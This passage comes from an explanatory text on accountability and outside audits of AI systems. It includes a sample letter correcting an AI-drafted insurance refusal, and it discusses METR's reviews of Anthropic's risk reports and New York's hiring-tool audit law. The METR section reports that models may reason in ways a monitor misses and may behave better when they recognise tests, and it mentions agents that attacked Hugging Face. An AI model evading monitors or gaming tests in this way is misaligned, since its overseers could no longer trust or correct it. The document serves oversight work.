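The insurer should write the explanation, since it took the decision and can reverse it. The integrator supplies the log and the replay results. Using the invented facts above, the letter could read:

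> Dear Mr Brandt,
>
> We were wrong to refuse your claim on 9 September. Your policy covers damage from a burst pipe (page 4). We will pay you $6,200 by 27 November.
>
> An AI system drafted our refusal using your claim form, your plumber's report and extracts from your policy. It applied the general exclusion for water damage on page 3 but not the exception for burst pipes on page 4. One of our claims handlers then approved the letter without correcting it.
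>
> Nothing in your claim justified the refusal. If the system had applied the exception, it would have accepted your claim. It did not receive your credit record or payment history.
>
> The system had changed to a new version eight days before the refusal. We ran your case many times on both versions, and the new one made this mistake much more often. The change was very probably the cause, but we cannot be certain, because the system can give different answers to the same case. We do not yet know why the new version makes this mistake.
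>
> We are checking other burst-pipe claims. If the delay cost you money, or if you disagree with the amount, please call Ana Ruiz on the number above. She can change our decision. You can also complain to the insurance regulator.

The payment comes first because it matters most to him. The second paragraph covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which Article 86 would require if it applied here. The third covers what would have changed the result, along the lines of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The insurer can make the statement about his credit record only if the log shows everything the system received.

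The letter leaves out version numbers, the prompt and the count of 38 wrong refusals in 100. Those belong in a technical file that the insurer can give to a regulator, a court or Mr Brandt's adviser. The letter also leaves out the model's own account of its reasons, which the insurer could not rely on.

If the insurer had not kept the draft, the second paragraph would have to change. It could say, "We did not keep the first version of this letter, so we cannot tell whether the AI system or a member of staff made the mistake." An insurer may find that sentence embarrassing, and its lawyers may want to remove it, but a confident account of what the software did would be a guess, and Mr Brandt might later find out that it was wrong. The payment doesn't depend on who or what made the mistake, so the insurer can send it at once.

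## Auditing the system and the division of duties

Mr Brandt's insurer investigated its own mistake, using records that the integrator supplied. Both firms had reasons to prefer some explanations to others, and Mr Brandt could check almost none of what they told him. An outside auditor can check such accounts for many policyholders at once, if the auditor sees the right evidence and doesn't depend too much on the firms for future work.

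### What an auditor can certify

An audit can cover the model, the deployed system, or the organisations and the handoffs between them. A good result for one doesn't apply to the others.

| What the auditor examines | A question about the claims letters | What the auditor can certify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does version 5.3 overlook exceptions in test policies? | Results on stated tests of one version | How it behaves with the integrator's prompt and an insurer's booklet |
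| Deployed system | How many of September's letters gave a wrong deadline? | An error rate for the letters and versions sampled | Whether the rate will hold after the next change |
| Organisations and handoffs | Did every insurer receive the burst-pipe warning and act on it? | That people carried out their tasks over a stated period | Whether those tasks were enough to make the letters right |

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for checks on a system's results and "assurance" for checks that also cover how people built and ran it, a distinction taken from business accounting. Many other writers call both an audit, so an insurer should ask what a firm selling an "AI audit" will examine. The certificate should name the versions, dates and questions the audit covered. Otherwise the integrator could show the insurers a certificate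 for the laboratory's model as if it covered the insurers' letters.

The auditor normally has no duty to run or repair the system after the audit. Its contract with the client should require it to keep its evidence, correct any finding that turns out to be wrong, and return to check the repairs, but the firms should design those repairs themselves. A policyholder has no contract with the auditor, and whether she could sue over a careless audit depends on local law.

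Auditors are also responsible for any harm their own tests cause, as the Irregular case showed. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run in real time. Their prompts should say "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open, rather than "You do not have internet access", which would then be false.

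### The steps of an audit

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out an influential early procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They wrote it for auditors inside a company who examine a system before launch. The auditors define the scope, map the people and parts involved, collect documents, run tests, and then reflect on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Inside auditors can usually get documents by asking a colleague. An outside auditor has to negotiate access, and needs some way to make the firms respond. For the claims letters, the steps could be:

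1. Scope. The insurers and the auditor write down the questions, such as "How often did letters about 60-day policies give a wrong deadline between January and June?"
2. Access. The contract lists the records, systems and staff that the auditor may see, and who may refuse a request.
3. Tests. The auditor chooses the letters itself, compares them with the policies, and traces a sample of warnings from one firm to the next.
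4. Findings. Each finding gives the evidence, the number of cases examined and anything the auditor could not check. The firms may correct facts in the draft, but the conclusions belong to the auditor.
5. Response. The accountable firm accepts or disputes each finding in writing, with a named owner and a date for the repair.
6. Follow-up. The auditor repeats the tests that failed and publishes what has changed.

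The auditor examines the handoffs by tracing warnings. It could pick 20 at random from the integrator's files and, for each one, ask a randomly chosen insurer for its copy and a record of what it did. If three never arrived, the firms have a problem that no test of the model would reveal. If all 20 arrived, the auditor should have only modest confidence in the result, because as many as 14% of warnings could still be going missing.

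The responsibility matrix gives the auditor a list of people to interview. Kim and colleagues start their process with such a matrix, then ask each person whether they did their part, and score the work against a table of good practice. They tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. It revealed problems specific to each system. But the researchers applied it themselves, and they don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better results.

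*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for checks on leading AI laboratories, defines four "assurance levels". They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The level describes how much confidence a reader can place in the findings, not how favorable they are to the company.

### Matching access to the question

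Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its replies. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and used the system, such as training data, documents and internal test results.

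| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How does the system respond to the cases the auditor thought of? | What would it do in rare cases, and why? |
| Weights | Can stronger attacks or further training bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss? | Where did that behaviour come from? |
| Documents, data and staff | What did the firm know, who decided, and what was the model trained on? | Are the records complete, and are the staff candid? |

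An auditor who can only query the system will probably miss rare faults, such as an error that affects one letter in 10,000. An auditor who has the weights could search for inputs that trigger the error without waiting for it to occur by chance. But this search takes skilled people and good tools, and the auditing game described earlier suggests that the auditor should ask for the training data first.

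After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published a list of what independent investigators of such incidents need. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the test environments, interview staff, and use automated classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

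Each item on the list helps auditors answer a different question. Transcripts show what an agent did, and running the model again can show whether it would have gone further under other conditions. A search of the training data might reveal that the developer had been rewarding similar behaviour for months. METR was due to get the first two items for its review of Anthropic's incidents. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reports that the terms included all the transcripts and "sampling access", the ability to query the models.

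Auditing the claims letters requires much less. The insurers' auditor can measure how often deadlines are wrong by comparing the letters with the policies, and use the logs and interviews to find out why nobody noticed. It would need the laboratory's help only if the evidence suggested that the model was at fault.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them since 2025. In most of these reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's argument without building its own. This approach is quicker, but it lets the company choose the starting point for the review.

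METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. "Sabotage" here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and interviewed key staff. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Opus 4 might be capable of some misaligned reasoning that it didn't write down, which a monitor reading its text would miss.

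An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version lists nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic fixed problems in its own report. The private exchange improved the report, but readers cannot see most of what was wrong with the first version.

METR dealt with this better in 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the nine issues, two of them significant, that METR dropped after Anthropic revised its text. METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements with the evidence. It thought that the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests as tests and behaved better as a result, and that Anthropic had shown little about the limits of what the model could do.

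For those limits, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that, within three months and with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have had good reasons, but they may also have felt pressured by their employer's questions, and METR could not tell how much that affected their answers.

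METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence does not exist before a release, when an audit would be most useful.

METR found the five redactions in Anthropic's report reasonable, although one passage removed to protect intellectual property was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. It did not, and METR only had to reword one minor point, but a company with that power could publish the favourable reviews and block the rest. METR disclosed the veto power and wants future agreements to allow redactions only.

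In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but its own tests and later experience with the model persuaded it. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR published both the original and updated versions of its review, and recommended the original.

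That report had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but much of its evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also subject to a veto. Anthropic made no redactions.

### The November assessment

METR had far more access for its next project, although the public got less of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took about 11 weeks. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of the work, which lists test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information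 it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on the redacted material.

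Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. This is a serious reason, but only Anthropic and METR can evaluate it.

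The most useful finding for anyone who relies on a supplier's documents came from comparing the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was arguably true, but few readers would have inferred a figure so close to two from it.

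In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer could not have reached either judgment without the private report.

The insurers' auditor could easily make the same comparison by reading the integrator's internal notes on a known fault beside the entry that the insurers received. The auditor might find that "seldom misses an exception" in the entry corresponds to a 9% miss rate in the notes.

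### New York City's mandatory audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits of some hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

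The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity. Suppose it selects 40% of women and 50% of men. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the highest group's rate:

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, so this result is at the threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a claim under older anti-discrimination law.

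The ratio also does not reflect how much data it is based on. If the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the tool treated both groups alike. With the same selection rates among 10,000 women and 10,000 men, it would almost never arise by chance.

Vendors can arrange one audit that pools data from many customers, and an employer that already uses the tool can rely on it if its own data went into the pool. Suppose ten employers each assess 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The tool selects half of the men at every employer and half of the women at nine of them, but only 20% of the women at the tenth. The pooled selection rate is 47% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.94. The tenth employer can publish that ratio even though its own is 0.4.

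*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested how much the law had made public. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs because their recruiters still exercised enough judgement. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it, so an applicant who finds no audit can't tell why.

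| Party | What it could do within the law | What applicants would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sell the tool without publishing anything, because the duties fall on the employer | Which employers use it |
| Employer | Decide that the tool doesn't "substantially" assist its recruiters | That the tool exists, or why the employer thinks the law doesn't apply |
| Auditor | Calculate the ratios from the data it receives | Whether the tool picks good employees, or disadvantages older or disabled people |

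Even if each party did its own part correctly, applicants could be left with almost nothing. The vendor knew the customers, the employer knew how much its recruiters relied on the scores, and the auditor knew the numbers, but the law did not require anyone to put these together.

Enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had received only two complaints about these tools. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The staff also placed test calls to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected 75% of them. Complaints were a weak trigger for enforcement because applicants have to know about a tool before they can complain about it.

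The first fine is at most $500. A company with a ratio of 0.5 might well prefer to pay that than to publish a figure that rejected applicants' lawyers could find. A simple amendment would give the regulator a list of employers to check by requiring every employer that buys such a tool to file a short statement. Employers that think the law doesn't cover them would also have to file, and explain why.

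### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars anyone who helped build or sell the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, from auditing it. But it still lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

METR avoids part of this problem because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews. However, METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free usage, and its work depends on that access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that the laboratories also decide who reviews them. A reviewer that publishes unfavourable findings may therefore worry that it won't be invited back.

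State legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405 and SB 813) considered outside checks on AI. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditor misconduct. That would help a buyer avoid a dishonest auditor, but it would not change who chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. This would give developers a good reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient body, so the scheme would depend heavily on how readily the state withdrew its approval.

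The federal approach is voluntary. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that six technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company that signed could presumably choose an auditor or evaluator likely to favor it.

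Anthropic has gone further on its own. In October it announced that six METR employees would have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models stay off limits. CNA describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, which works on biological risks) | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
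| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly dispute |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much as in the second tier |

The third tier removes the veto that applied to METR's earlier reviews and lets Anthropic require only narrowly defined redactions. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers published, so the terms seem to have improved during the talks. McCandlish has said that the November assessment was separate from this arrangement, which means it doesn't show how narrow the redactions will be in practice.

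The fifty insurers could choose the auditor for the claims letters together. A $100,000 audit would cost each of them $2,000. The integrator would have to cooperate but would have no say in the choice. The insurers would still prefer a clean report, so changing auditors every few years would help, as would sending the findings to the insurance regulator and the client at the same time.

### Objections to outside audits

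Some critics think the teams are far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people surely can't vouch for a whole company, but a small team can test a specific claim, as METR did with the two versions of the August report. Readers may take a narrow finding for a general one, so each report should list what the team did not have time to examine.

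In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that there is much to audit yet. She argues that the science of whether AI systems might escape human control is too young for settled methods, and that companies don't make the kind of standard claims an outsider could confirm or refute. She worries that an auditor's opaque judgement will replace evidence that other researchers could argue over.

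This seems a fair warning for audits of laboratories. In the dispute about Anthropic's threshold, METR could call a crossing only "plausible", even with the private data. The objection is much weaker for the claims letters, because the policy states the appeal period and anyone can compare the two documents. Bias in hiring falls between these cases, because the impact ratio is a standard measure but people still disagree about what an employer should do when it is 0.8.

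Cotra's argument also counts against heavy redaction, because other researchers cannot improve the methods if only METR and Anthropic can see the evidence. thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Under a less dramatic standing arrangement, a public body with its own experts could read the unredacted version, keep the trade secrets confidential, and publish a view on whether the redactions were justified and whether the redacted material supports the report's conclusions.
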